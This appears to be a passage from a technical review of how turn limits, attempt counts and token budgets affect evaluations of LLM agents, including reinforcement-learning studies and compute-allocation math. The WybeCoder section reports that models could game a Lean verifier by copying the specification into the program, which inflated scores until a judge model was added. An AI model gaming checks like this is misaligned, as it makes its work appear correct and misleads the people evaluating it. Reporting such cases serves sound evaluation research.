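The split between questions gained and lost was 5 to 1 both for questions that require searches in sequence and for comparison questions. Together that makes 10 gained and 2 lost, and by the same test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues describe the expansion as specific to sequential questions, but these results are only moderate evidence that reinforcement learning helped with search questions in general, and no evidence that it helped more with the sequential ones.

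The result also depends on when training stopped. At step 850 of 1,000, the agent solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the original. A variant with an extra reward for unusual searches, whose training ended early at step 700, also solved 78.

To check for sampling noise, Zhai and colleagues simulated 1,000 repetitions of the evaluation, redrawing 64 attempts per question at that question's observed success rate. A question with no observed successes stays unsolved in every repetition, and a question with one success becomes unsolved in 36% of them, so the number solved can fall but not rise. The reinforcement-trained agent solved an average of 77.2 bridge questions in the simulation, with a 95% interval of 74 to 80, below the 81 it actually solved. An average drop of 3.8 means that at least ten of the 81 questions had only one or a few successes in 64 attempts.

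The researchers argue that the gain is real because the interval for the number of questions gained, 2 to 8, stays above zero. This is not a useful test, because some questions will always appear to be gained when two sets of attempts are compared. The interval for the maths control also stays above zero, at 1 to 6, even though reinforcement learning made no overall difference there.

The evidence for a difference from imitation training is stronger. The reinforcement-trained and imitation-trained agents had different outcomes on ten bridge questions, and the reinforcement-trained agent solved nine of those. By the same sign test, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. This result still calls for some caution because it is the most lopsided of several comparisons of models and categories.

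Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both agents trained on the same questions. But the agents also differed in how much they practised. The imitation-trained agent went through 200 solutions three times in about 12 minutes, while the one trained by reinforcement learning made 16,000 attempts over 55 hours. Wu and colleagues, who had tested ProRL, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on a much larger set of problems. There, imitation maintained or raised coverage at 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. The loss on bridge questions may therefore reflect the small set of uniform solutions more than imitation itself.

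### How the trained agent changed

Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the agent used what it found, not what it searched for. They examined the five bridge questions that only the reinforcement-trained agent solved. The original agent usually found the linking name in its first search, but then rephrased the question, wrote too narrow a query, or picked the wrong name. The trained agent began with nearly the same search but copied the linking name into its next query.

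This cannot fully explain the lead, because the trained agent was also four questions ahead at T = 1, where there is no next query. It may also have learned to phrase its answers in the form that exact matching requires. The agents' scores on comparison questions when they answered without searching suggest that form matters a great deal. Many of these questions offer two possible answers, so random guessing should solve nearly all of those within 64 attempts. Yet the original agent solved only 6 of 100, the reinforcement-trained agent 24 and the imitation-trained agent 67.

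The researchers also measured how well the original model predicted the trained agent's successful trajectories. The original model's perplexity was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, which they interpret as a sign that training had changed the reasoning more. But its perplexity on the imitation-trained agent's trajectories was 2.73 and 3.93, almost the same ratio. Reasoning may simply be harder to predict than queries, which often repeat words from the question.

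In another test, both agents answered questions using the search results from one agent's successful trajectories. With the original agent's results, the original agent answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the trained agent answered 11. With the trained agent's results, each answered 12 of 81 correctly. Differences of one or two questions are too small to show whether better searching or better reasoning caused the improvement.

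In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the original agent used an average of 40 different query sequences, the reinforcement-trained agent 46 and the imitation-trained agent 15. Imitation made the agent's searches much more uniform, which helps explain why it missed questions that the others occasionally solved.

### A boundary that includes almost everything

The formal definition of the capability boundary lets k tend to infinity. Almost any answer has some chance of appearing, so nearly every question falls within the boundary of both agents. Training can then almost never expand capability, and the five gained questions count as efficiency improvements.

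In the experiment, Zhai and colleagues instead use the questions solved at least once in 64 attempts. They describe the gained questions as outside the original agent's reach "at any sampling budget", but 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6% per attempt. They also conclude that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to use strategies it already had and added few new ones, which suggests a gain in efficiency.

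Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a question as accessible only if its success rate exceeds a stated positive threshold. In experiments, they fix the number of attempts and sort questions by which model solved them. At T = 5, both agents solved 76 of the bridge questions, only the trained one solved 5, only the original solved 1, and neither solved 18. The 5 questions that only the trained agent solved made up 6% of its successes. This share was at most 2% in six of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, but their budgets of 1,024 or more attempts left fewer questions that only the trained model could solve.

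### When more turns lower the score

Zhai and colleagues also state that pass@(k,T) never falls as T rises. In their proof, an attempt that reaches the right answer within two searches is still correct when the limit is five, because the agent leaves the other three unused.

Their results contradict this. On comparison questions, the original agent's pass@1 rose from 27.7% with one search to 31.6% with two, then fell to 20.1% with three and 18.6% with five. Each figure is an average over 6,400 attempts, and the fall from two searches to five is at least 17 times its standard error, so sampling noise cannot explain it.

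The proof assumes that the agent acts the same way whatever its limit and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Even if the agent doesn't know its limit, having to answer after two searches may lead it to give a correct answer that it would have abandoned after a third. This could explain the fall on comparison questions.

The choice of T can change whether training appears to help. The reinforcement-trained agent's pass@1 on comparison questions was 9 points higher than the original agent's at T = 5, but nearly 2 points lower at T = 2. Most of the apparent gain at T = 5 arises because the original agent did worse with more searches, while the trained agent's score hardly changed. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting the best score at any limit up to T, which by definition cannot fall as T rises.

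Other agents also lose correct answers when they search more. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won a World Cup that had not yet happened. As the search limit rose from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven and then fell slightly. The share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

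Telling an agent its limit changes its behaviour too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult web research questions and up to ten uses each of a search tool and a page reader. Its accuracy was 10.3%, but rose to 12.8% when the software reported the remaining budget after every step and gave brief advice on using it. Without those reports, accuracy was 12.6% with a limit of 100 uses per tool, and the agent averaged only about 14 searches. Accuracy can therefore plateau as T increases because the agent has stopped using its turns.

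Agents that know about a tight limit can also combine steps. Huang and colleagues gave models a chain of ten small steps, each needing the previous answer. The models could read all the instructions from the start. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, when told they had three turns, completed the chain in every run by writing a script. An older DeepSeek model, which worked through the steps one or two turns at a time, never finished. When the researchers encrypted each step with the answer to the one before, no model could complete even six steps in three turns.

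## Reinforcement-trained agents under tight turn limits

On HotpotQA's comparison questions, the reinforcement-trained agent was ahead with five searches but slightly behind with two. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on other tasks. Their trained agents outperformed the base models at every number of attempts up to 128 per task, but lost that lead when each attempt was limited to a few turns.

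The four main environments differ in their full turn limits and in what an agent does each turn. In FrozenLake, it moves one square across a grid, avoiding holes (70 turns). In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a complete program and sees the unit-test results (10 turns). In BFCL-v3, it calls software tools (24 turns), and in InterCode-SQL, it submits a database query (10 turns). The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO. During training and testing, the prompt included the turn limit and the number of turns left.

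The trained agents' lead at large k also appeared with two other training algorithms, GiGPO and PPO, with two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up within tens or hundreds of attempts. The agents' pass@k curves could still cross beyond 128 attempts. All models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which may have suited some better than others.

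### Where the lead disappears

Zhu and colleagues then held k at 8 and varied the turn limit T. The table gives pass@8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, before and after training with GRPO:

| Environment | 25% of full limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0% → 31.9% | 49.5% → 58.8% | 52.7% → 68.5% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8% → 31.5% | 51.6% → 54.5% | 54.6% → 60.8% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
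| BFCL-v3 | 4.8% → 3.8% | 23.2% → 27.5% | 29.4% → 39.0% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8% → 27.0% | 34.9% → 40.5% | 37.6% → 45.7% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

At a quarter of the full turn limit, training lowered one model's score in all four environments. The 4-billion-parameter model scored lower in three and the same in the fourth. Some of these differences are a point or less and could be noise, but the 11-point loss on DeepCoder-MT is large. At half the limit, GRPO-trained models of both sizes scored highest in every environment.

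A tight limit makes some tasks impossible for any agent, which could shrink a lead without any change in how well the agents play. If the shortest route across a FrozenLake map takes 20 moves, no agent can finish it in 17. The researchers compared the scores with a structural upper bound, the share of tasks still possible at each limit. For BFCL, they took it from the length of the annotated reference solutions. For DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, the bound is always 100% because the first submission can be correct. The bound fell on FrozenLake and BFCL as the limit tightened, but both models' scores stayed well below it.

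The bound is loose because a model could solve any problem with its first program, but is unlikely to do so on a hard one. The reversals are stronger evidence because impossible tasks could explain why two scores are close, but not why the trained model scores lower.

One likely cause is that GRPO gave the same reward for a solution on the second submission as for one on the tenth. Suppose one agent's first program is right 40% of the time and each later one fixes a failure 5% of the time, while another agent's rates are 25% and 15%. With two submissions, the first agent solves 43% of problems and the second 36%. With ten, the first solves 62% and the second 83%. Training at a limit of ten would favour the second agent, even though its first program is less often right.

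### Worse actions, better recoveries

To compare single actions, Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate states, half from each model's trajectories. They then sampled 16 actions from each model in every state and averaged their quality. In DeepCoder-MT, quality was the share of unit tests that the submitted program passed. In FrozenLake, it was the move's exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. A move has a higher value the closer it leaves the agent to the goal, and a value of zero if the agent can no longer reach the goal in the remaining turns.

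They also tested states that followed an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the state if the move took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program, and they kept the result if it passed fewer tests. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
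| The same, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after an injected error, base model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after an injected error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was thus slightly worse at choosing an action in an ordinary state, but better after an error. Its actions also compared more favourably late in a trajectory than early. Recovery takes turns, and even a single wrong move in FrozenLake usually uses two, one to make it and one to undo it, so an agent that is good at recovering needs a looser turn limit to benefit from that skill.

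The DeepCoder-MT measure may undervalue some actions, because a program that fails more tests can still reveal what the next version needs. Injected errors also differ from an agent's own, which may come from a persistent misunderstanding. A test on BFCL avoids injected errors by using 191 trajectories in which one of the models had made a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

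The trained model also completes more tasks from the start, so its higher completion rates after an error don't by themselves show a special skill at recovery. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 decisive mistakes in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and let each model continue from there. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered in 8.3% of replays, and one trained both to avoid such mistakes and to recover from them did so in 72.7%. A version trained only to avoid them still recovered in 45.8%, which shows how much general competence can contribute. The change between the first two rows of the table is therefore better evidence of a gain in recovery.

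Agents that recover from only some of their errors may do no better than agents that recover from none. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent trajectories that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the trajectories where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so these figures don't isolate the effect of recovery.

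### Plausible actions in improbable trajectories

Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's behaviour is under the base model. For each action on Terminal-Bench, they computed the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum over the action's tokens of

−log(probability of the token under the base model)

The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The difference of 1.95 makes a typical action by the trained model about seven times less probable than one by the base model, which is a modest gap for a whole command. Over 20 actions, however, the gap compounds to a factor of about 10^17.

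The researchers added up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the responses in a whole trajectory, then subtracted the base model's total from the trained model's. The difference reached about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories, so the trained model was about 10^99 times more likely to write them than the base model was. The difference was 26 for the base model's successful trajectories. The gap remained when they compared trajectories of similar length on the same task. They suggest that training makes the model better at combining familiar actions into long sequences, which could explain how it solves tasks that the base model misses in 128 attempts.

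However, the first measurement includes only the actions, while the second also includes the reasoning before them, so changes in reasoning could account for much of the gap. More importantly, the probability of writing one exact trajectory is not the probability of solving the task. At 10.25 per action, the base model has only about one chance in 10^89 of writing a particular sequence of 20 of its own actions, yet it writes some such sequence whenever it runs. Its success rate is the total probability of all successful trajectories, including those with different wording or a different route, and the likelihoods of a few recorded ones do not give that total.

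A base model's pass@k is therefore a poor upper bound on what training can achieve. It estimates how often the base model succeeds at a given k and T, but training can make a very rare sequence of actions common without adding any new action, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task.

### Varying the limit during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called BudgetMix. For each training task, it randomly picks a turn limit of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit. The prompt includes this limit, all attempts in the group share it, and an attempt that runs out of turns receives no reward. Training is otherwise unchanged.

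On DeepCoder-MT at a quarter of the turn limit, BudgetMix raised the 8-billion-parameter GRPO model's score from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the base model's 42.8%. At the full limit, the model scored 66.8% with BudgetMix and 66.5% with ordinary training. Across two model sizes, three algorithms and four environments, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and 1.3 at the full limit. At a quarter of the limit, all 24 BudgetMix models beat their base models, compared with nine of the 24 ordinarily trained models. The deficit under tight limits seems to come from always training with the same generous limit, and reinforcement learning can avoid it.

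In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on a grid game and on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests by writing Python. After ordinary training, an agent used about the same amount of its budget whatever limit the prompt stated. Agents trained with rewards that depended on the limit did adapt to it. Some made about 1.9 tool calls per turn under a ten-turn limit, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 under a limit of 32.

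Their results also suggest that BudgetMix might improve if it let attempts run past the limit but gave those attempts no reward. One of their methods, Trunc, is nearly the same as BudgetMix, since it stops each attempt at a randomly chosen limit and rewards only success within it. On average, Trunc scored 7.6 points below the best method at each budget. Gate, which lets attempts run past the limit without rewarding those that do, scored 3.3 points below. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra turns, which training can then discourage. Those turns also slow training.

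### Rankings that depend on the limit

A ranking of two models at one turn limit may not hold at another. Zhu and colleagues tested small models in four main environments, and ran detailed tests of single actions in only two of those. Their evidence can't show how large the effect is in leading commercial models, whose developers may already vary turn limits in training.

Larger models differ in how many turns they need. The SWE-bench team (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 the same simple agent software and up to 250 steps per task. Their final scores were similar, but GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until around 100. A 30-step limit would have made GPT-5 look much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4. In *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in 3D scenes, the agents' ranking changed as the step limit rose from 10 to 150.

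Token limits have a similar effect on single answers. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models on GSM8K. With 256 tokens per answer, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%, but with 1,024 or more, GPT-OSS 20B ranked first. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led when cut-off answers counted as failures, but Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four models finished.

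*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that a longer budget lowered the average score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model but raised that of a 397-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average fell partly because only completed runs were scored, and the longer budget let more of its weak runs finish.

The share of attempts that reach the limit can show whether a higher limit is likely to change a ranking. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply conflicting information, with a stated limit of 20 steps per task. Claude Opus 5 solved 151 tasks and ran out of steps on 3, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 122 and ran out on 244. If a higher limit let Gemini finish 30 of those 244 tasks, the two models would be about level. The highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 26 steps per task, which suggests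 that it had a higher limit than the others.

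## Dividing a fixed budget between more attempts and longer ones

A fixed token budget allows one long attempt, a few medium ones or many short ones. The best division depends on how an attempt's chance of success grows with its length and on how many tokens each further turn uses.

### The allocation rule

Let F(t) be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds within t tokens. If an evaluator splits a budget of B tokens equally among k independent attempts, each gets B/k tokens, so

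pass@k = 1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

To find the best split, define H(t) = −ln(1 − F(t)), which starts at zero and rises as success becomes more likely. If each attempt has length t = B/k, the probability that all of them fail is

(1 − F(t))^(B/t) = e^(−B × H(t)/t)

Since B is fixed, the best attempt length is the t that maximizes H(t)/t. The slope of H at any point is the chance of success per token for an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and H(t)/t is its average over the first t tokens.

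If the chance of success per token is constant, H(t)/t is the same at every length, and how the budget is divided makes no difference. If the chance rises throughout an attempt, one attempt should get the whole budget. If it falls throughout, it is better to stop early and start again. Suppose that one attempt with the whole budget succeeds 63% of the time. If the budget is instead split equally among four attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 63% when the chance per token is constant. It is only 22% when the chance per token grows in proportion to the tokens already spent, and 86% when the chance per token is inversely proportional to the square root of the tokens spent.

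A rising chance is natural when a task needs several steps in a row. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models such tasks with the same probability of success at every step, and finds that a single sequence is best when the total token budget is fixed. Suppose a task has two steps that each take a million tokens on average, with a constant chance of finishing the step on each token. One attempt of 2 million tokens succeeds 59% of the time, while two attempts of a million tokens each succeed 46% of the time, because the second attempt has to start again from the first step.

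We would expect an attempt's chance of success to fall as it runs longer if the agent commits early to an approach. If some approaches work quickly and others never work, most attempts still running after a long time are using one that never will. Restarting lets the agent choose again and possibly pick one that works.

The rule applies to individual tasks, and applying it to a benchmark's average curve can give the wrong answer. Suppose the model has a constant one-in-a-million chance of success per token on half the tasks and a constant one-in-100-million chance on the other half. With 10 million tokens per task, it solves 55% of the tasks, whether it uses them for one attempt or splits them across ten. But the average curve flattens once the model has solved the easy tasks, which looks like a falling chance per token. An evaluator who put that curve into the formula would predict that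 ten attempts of a million tokens each solve 98% of the tasks.

### Minimum lengths and restarts

Suppose an agent needs 5 million tokens to complete a task, and succeeds 60% of the time if it gets that many. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the options are:

| Division of 10 million tokens | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One attempt of 10 million | 0.60 |
| Two attempts of 5 million | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 |
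| Ten attempts of 1 million | 0 |

The single attempt wastes half its budget, because the second 5 million tokens add nothing. The ten short attempts all run out of tokens before the agent can finish. An evaluator who saw only those ten failures might conclude that the agent can't do the task, and more attempts of the same length would seem to confirm it.

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied a similar problem in 1993, for randomized algorithms whose running time varies from run to run. They proved that if the distribution of running times is known, stopping every unfinished run at the same well-chosen cutoff and restarting minimizes the expected total time. In the example above, the best cutoff is 5 million tokens, and the expected total is 5/0.6, or about 8.3 million tokens.

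When the distribution of running times is unknown, "Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms" proposes cutoffs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in any unit of time. The expected total running time is then worse than the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor. This guarantee is of little use with a small fixed budget. If the unit is a million tokens, the schedule spends 24 million tokens before it starts an attempt of 5 million or more. The theory also assumes that success can be detected during a run, so applying it to language models requires a reliable verifier.

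### How much the required length varies

There is evidence that real agent tasks have a fairly sharp minimum length, somewhat like the one in the example. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues study why average success rates in recent agent evaluations rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget per attempt. They find that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on each task therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the budget grows, which they explain with a random-walk model. The average rises smoothly because it combines many tasks that need different lengths.

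Serial scaling differs from parallel scaling because this variation is narrow. For example, a task might typically need 5 million tokens, with the requirement varying by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). An attempt that stops at 1 million tokens would succeed about once in 4,200 tries, and 50 such attempts would have a 1.2% chance of at least one success. A single attempt with all 50 million tokens would almost certainly succeed. If the requirement instead varied by a factor of 10 in either direction, each short attempt would succeed 24% of the time. Fifty of them would almost certainly include a success, while the single long attempt would succeed only 84% of the time.

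Testing at full length takes a lot of compute. Jorgensen and colleagues allowed 50 million tokens per run, with five runs on each of 107 tasks, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. They found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each stopped at a million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. However, it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will solve for the first time, and they conclude that evaluators will have to keep raising the budget per attempt.

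### Cost per attempt

Attempts of different lengths also differ in price. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, a budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts, and all of them fail with probability

(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(C × ln(1 − p)/c)

The best type of attempt is therefore the one with the most negative value of ln(1 − p)/c. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, prove that mixing types can't improve on using this type alone, as long as the budget is large compared with the price of one attempt. Each dollar spent on a given type multiplies the probability of failure by the same factor, so every dollar should go to the type with the smallest factor.

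A higher price can reverse the choice between short and long attempts:

| Type of attempt | Price | p | ln(1 − p)/c | Success with $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | $1 | 20% | −0.223 | 93.1% |
| Long, at a low price | $2 | 50% | −0.347 | 98.4% |
| Long, at a high price | $4 | 50% | −0.173 | 87.5% |

A common alternative is to minimise c/p, the average cost of a success when attempts continue until one works. The two measures nearly agree when p is small but can disagree when p is large. An attempt that costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time has an average cost per success of $5.56, compared with $5.00 for the short attempt in the table. Yet with $10 to spend on one task, the chance of at least one success is 99% with two of the $5 attempts and 89% with ten short ones. The average cost matters more to someone with many tasks and no strict limit on spending for any one of them.

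Dong and Shigida note that their rule applies to a single task with fixed probabilities. Across a benchmark, a mixture of types can do better than any single type because different types may solve different tasks.

### Why later turns cost more

At every turn, an agent's model receives the whole conversation so far, including its earlier actions and the environment's responses. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reprocesses a total of 90,000 earlier tokens over 10 turns and 9.9 million over 100 turns, which is 110 times as many for ten times the turns.

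Many providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the results of processing the earlier text and charging less when the same text comes back. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, list GPT-5's prices per million tokens as $1.25 for new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, those prices give:

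| Division of 100 turns | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 100 turns | $12.88 | $1.96 |
| Ten attempts of 10 turns | $1.63 | $0.82 |

Caching reduces the price of the long attempt from about eight times that of the short ones to 2.4 times. It makes re-reading cheaper, but the amount of re-reading still grows with the square of the number of turns. Discounts also vary by model. On the same price list, cached input for Qwen3-235B costs half as much as new input, not a tenth. But a short attempt may spend much of its budget learning how the environment works, and every restart repeats that work.

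The model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows quadratically with the length of the text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that parallel attempts can therefore often produce more tokens than one long attempt for the same amount of computation. This can cancel the advantage that one long attempt has when the number of tokens is fixed.

Comparing the gain from doubling k with the gain from one more turn is therefore misleading unless both use the same amount of the budget. Doubling the number of attempts doubles both the turns and the re-reading. Raising the limit from five turns to six adds at most a fifth to the number of turns and a half to the re-reading. It adds nothing on attempts that finish within five turns. In Zhai and colleagues' search experiment, a second search gained nine bridge questions and quadrupling the attempts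 gained six. But the second search added up to 64 searches per question and the extra attempts added only 48, so the gain per search was about the same.

### A measured trade between attempts and turns

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the best way to divide a fixed budget between more attempts and longer ones. Its agents write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, in a framework built on the formal language Lean. At each turn, the model submits code and proofs and receives Lean's error messages. Lean checks the proofs, so an accepted program meets its formal specification. The model could still cheat by copying a computable specification into the program, so a separate model judged whether each program was a genuine step-by-step implementation. Adding this judge lowered one GPT-5 score from 75.1% to 51.9%.

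The researchers gave GPT-5 up to 32 attempts of up to 32 turns each on problems from the Clever benchmark, then calculated the best combination of attempts (k) and turn limit (T) for each total number of model calls. The best turn limit was between 6 and 16, except at the largest budgets. With attempts capped at 32, using more than 512 calls required a limit longer than 16 turns.

This suggests that the chance of success per turn, averaged from the start of an attempt, peaks in that range. The first few rounds of error messages help the model fix its proof, but later on a fresh start helps more than another correction. Gloeckle and colleagues measured the budget in calls. Later calls cost more because they include more text, so a budget in dollars would favour the same turn limit or a lower one. The optimum is an average for one model on one benchmark, and a hard problem may need more turns.

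An agent's design can change the point at which starting again becomes better than continuing. In another system, the researchers split each proof into separate goals and gave these to several agents at once. When an agent found that a goal was unprovable, the system changed the program but kept the proofs that still applied. Running a second copy of this system became better than extending the first only after about 1,200 model calls, compared with about 22 for the simple agent.

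The more elaborate system is not necessarily more efficient, since a slow start can also delay the point at which a second copy is worthwhile. On Clever, GPT-5 solved 53.8% of the problems with up to 16 simple attempts of 32 turns each, but 46.6% with the multi-agent system, which had up to 128 agents with 8 turns each. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the multi-agent system, solving 34.2% against 32.8% with simple attempts.

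### Repairing a program or writing a new one

A language model can repair a faulty program instead of starting again if it sees the error. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) was among the first papers to compare repair with independent attempts at an equal budget, counting every program, draft or repair, as one unit. On problems from APPS, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times its pass@20 when it wrote ten drafts and one repair for each, but 0.97 times its pass@22 when it wrote two drafts and ten repairs for each.

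Generating more first drafts consistently helped, but attempting more repairs per draft often did not. The models were weak at diagnosing the errors. When human programmers explained the faults to GPT-4, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Newer models are better at repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared up to four rounds of repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval:

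| Model | Repair | Tokens | Five attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the comparison is biased towards repair because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent attempts appear to have continued to five on every problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved about 83% of the problems on its first try. If its independent attempts had also stopped after a success, they would have used at most about 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. By the same estimate, independent attempts would also have used fewer tokens than repair for the other three models. The success rates are a fairer comparison than the token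 counts, although the repairs used a temperature of 0 and the independent attempts used 0.8.

### Two opposite results in competitive programming

In competitive programming, refining a solution worked better in one recent experiment, and making independent attempts worked better in another. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, judge whether it was correct, and refine it in response to its own criticism. They tested it on 456 difficult contest problems. Single solutions used about 60,000 tokens each and were correct 34% of the time.

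With 160,000 tokens per problem, repeated refinement solved about 49% of the problems and parallel attempts about 45%. Refinement levelled off near 55% at about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 separate sequences of up to 16 rounds each then raised the score to 61%, at an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. This matches the allocation rule, since new attempts became useful once extending an attempt had stopped helping.

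The model had to choose one of its parallel programs by judging them itself, so the parallel score is not pass@k. In a separate test with an earlier version of the model, its choice among eight attempts was right about 48% of the time, while at least one of the eight was right about 54% of the time. With perfect selection, the parallel attempts might therefore have matched refinement at similar budgets.

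Dong and Shigida had a near-perfect selector, the official judging system of the contest site Codeforces. They tested several models on 216 problems, with up to $2 per problem. In one method, they repeatedly asked the model for a complete solution. In another, they spent the whole budget on one run of SWE-agent, software that lets a model write, run and debug code in a terminal. In a third, they split the budget among three runs.

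Repeated single answers solved more problems than either agent method at every budget, whether measured in dollars or in model calls, even though the agent used caching. The researchers also estimated success rates (p) and costs (c) in detail for Claude Sonnet 4 on one fairly easy problem, which it solved in just under 30% of single calls. The agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, and it had a worse ln(1 − p)/c than a single call. Common faults in the agents' failed attempts on the full set of problems were inefficient algorithms and repeated small changes to an approach that could not work.

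Plain repeated sampling beat the agent here, but under favourable conditions. The Codeforces judge could pick out one correct program among dozens, whereas an agent run produced a single solution. Contest problems also include all the information needed to solve them, so an agent gains little by exploring. But a model fixing a bug in a large codebase may have almost no chance of success if it can't open the files, however many attempts it makes. The results also depend on training. SWE-agent is a general tool, while Zhang and colleagues trained their model on the same cycle of criticism and refinement that it used in the test.

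### When agents must keep working

F(t) cannot fall as t grows, but measured scores can, as the search agent's did on comparison questions. Li and colleagues found many such cases with General AgentBench, a set of 496 coding, search, reasoning and tool-use tasks that share one large collection of tools.

They tested five models with several limits on the length of the conversation. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the software told it to continue until it reached the limit. Here are some of the results:

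| Model and type of task | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 13.9% | 27.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 5.1% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool use | 48.9% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tool use | 48.3% | 46.5% | 31.7% |

Some of the changes may be due to chance, since every limit required a fresh run. Qwen3-235B's drop in coding from 27.7% to 18.4% amounts to 12 of 130 tasks. But Gemini's tool-use score fell at every step after the first, which is harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the accumulated text interferes with the agents' original reasoning, causing them to abandon correct answers. Neither summarising the conversation before each turn nor adding feedback from GPT-5 prevented the declines, although the feedback usually raised the scores.

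These declines occurred partly because the agents were forced to continue. An agent that could stop when satisfied might keep more of its correct answers, and a verifier that ended the run at the first success would eliminate the decline. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm of working too long than about the value of a higher limit that agents don't have to use.

Li and colleagues define a plateau as the point after which further increases in length bring no statistically significant gain. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the plateau began at 112,000 tokens, where the model scored 20.1%. At the next increase in length, a gain smaller than about 2.5 percentage points would not have been statistically significant, so a model can still be improving slowly after it reaches a plateau by this definition.

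On the same search tasks, four separate attempts by Qwen3-235B beat the best single long run, even without a perfect selector. At least one of the four succeeded 26.6% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 23.0% of the time. However, the four attempts may also have used more tokens.

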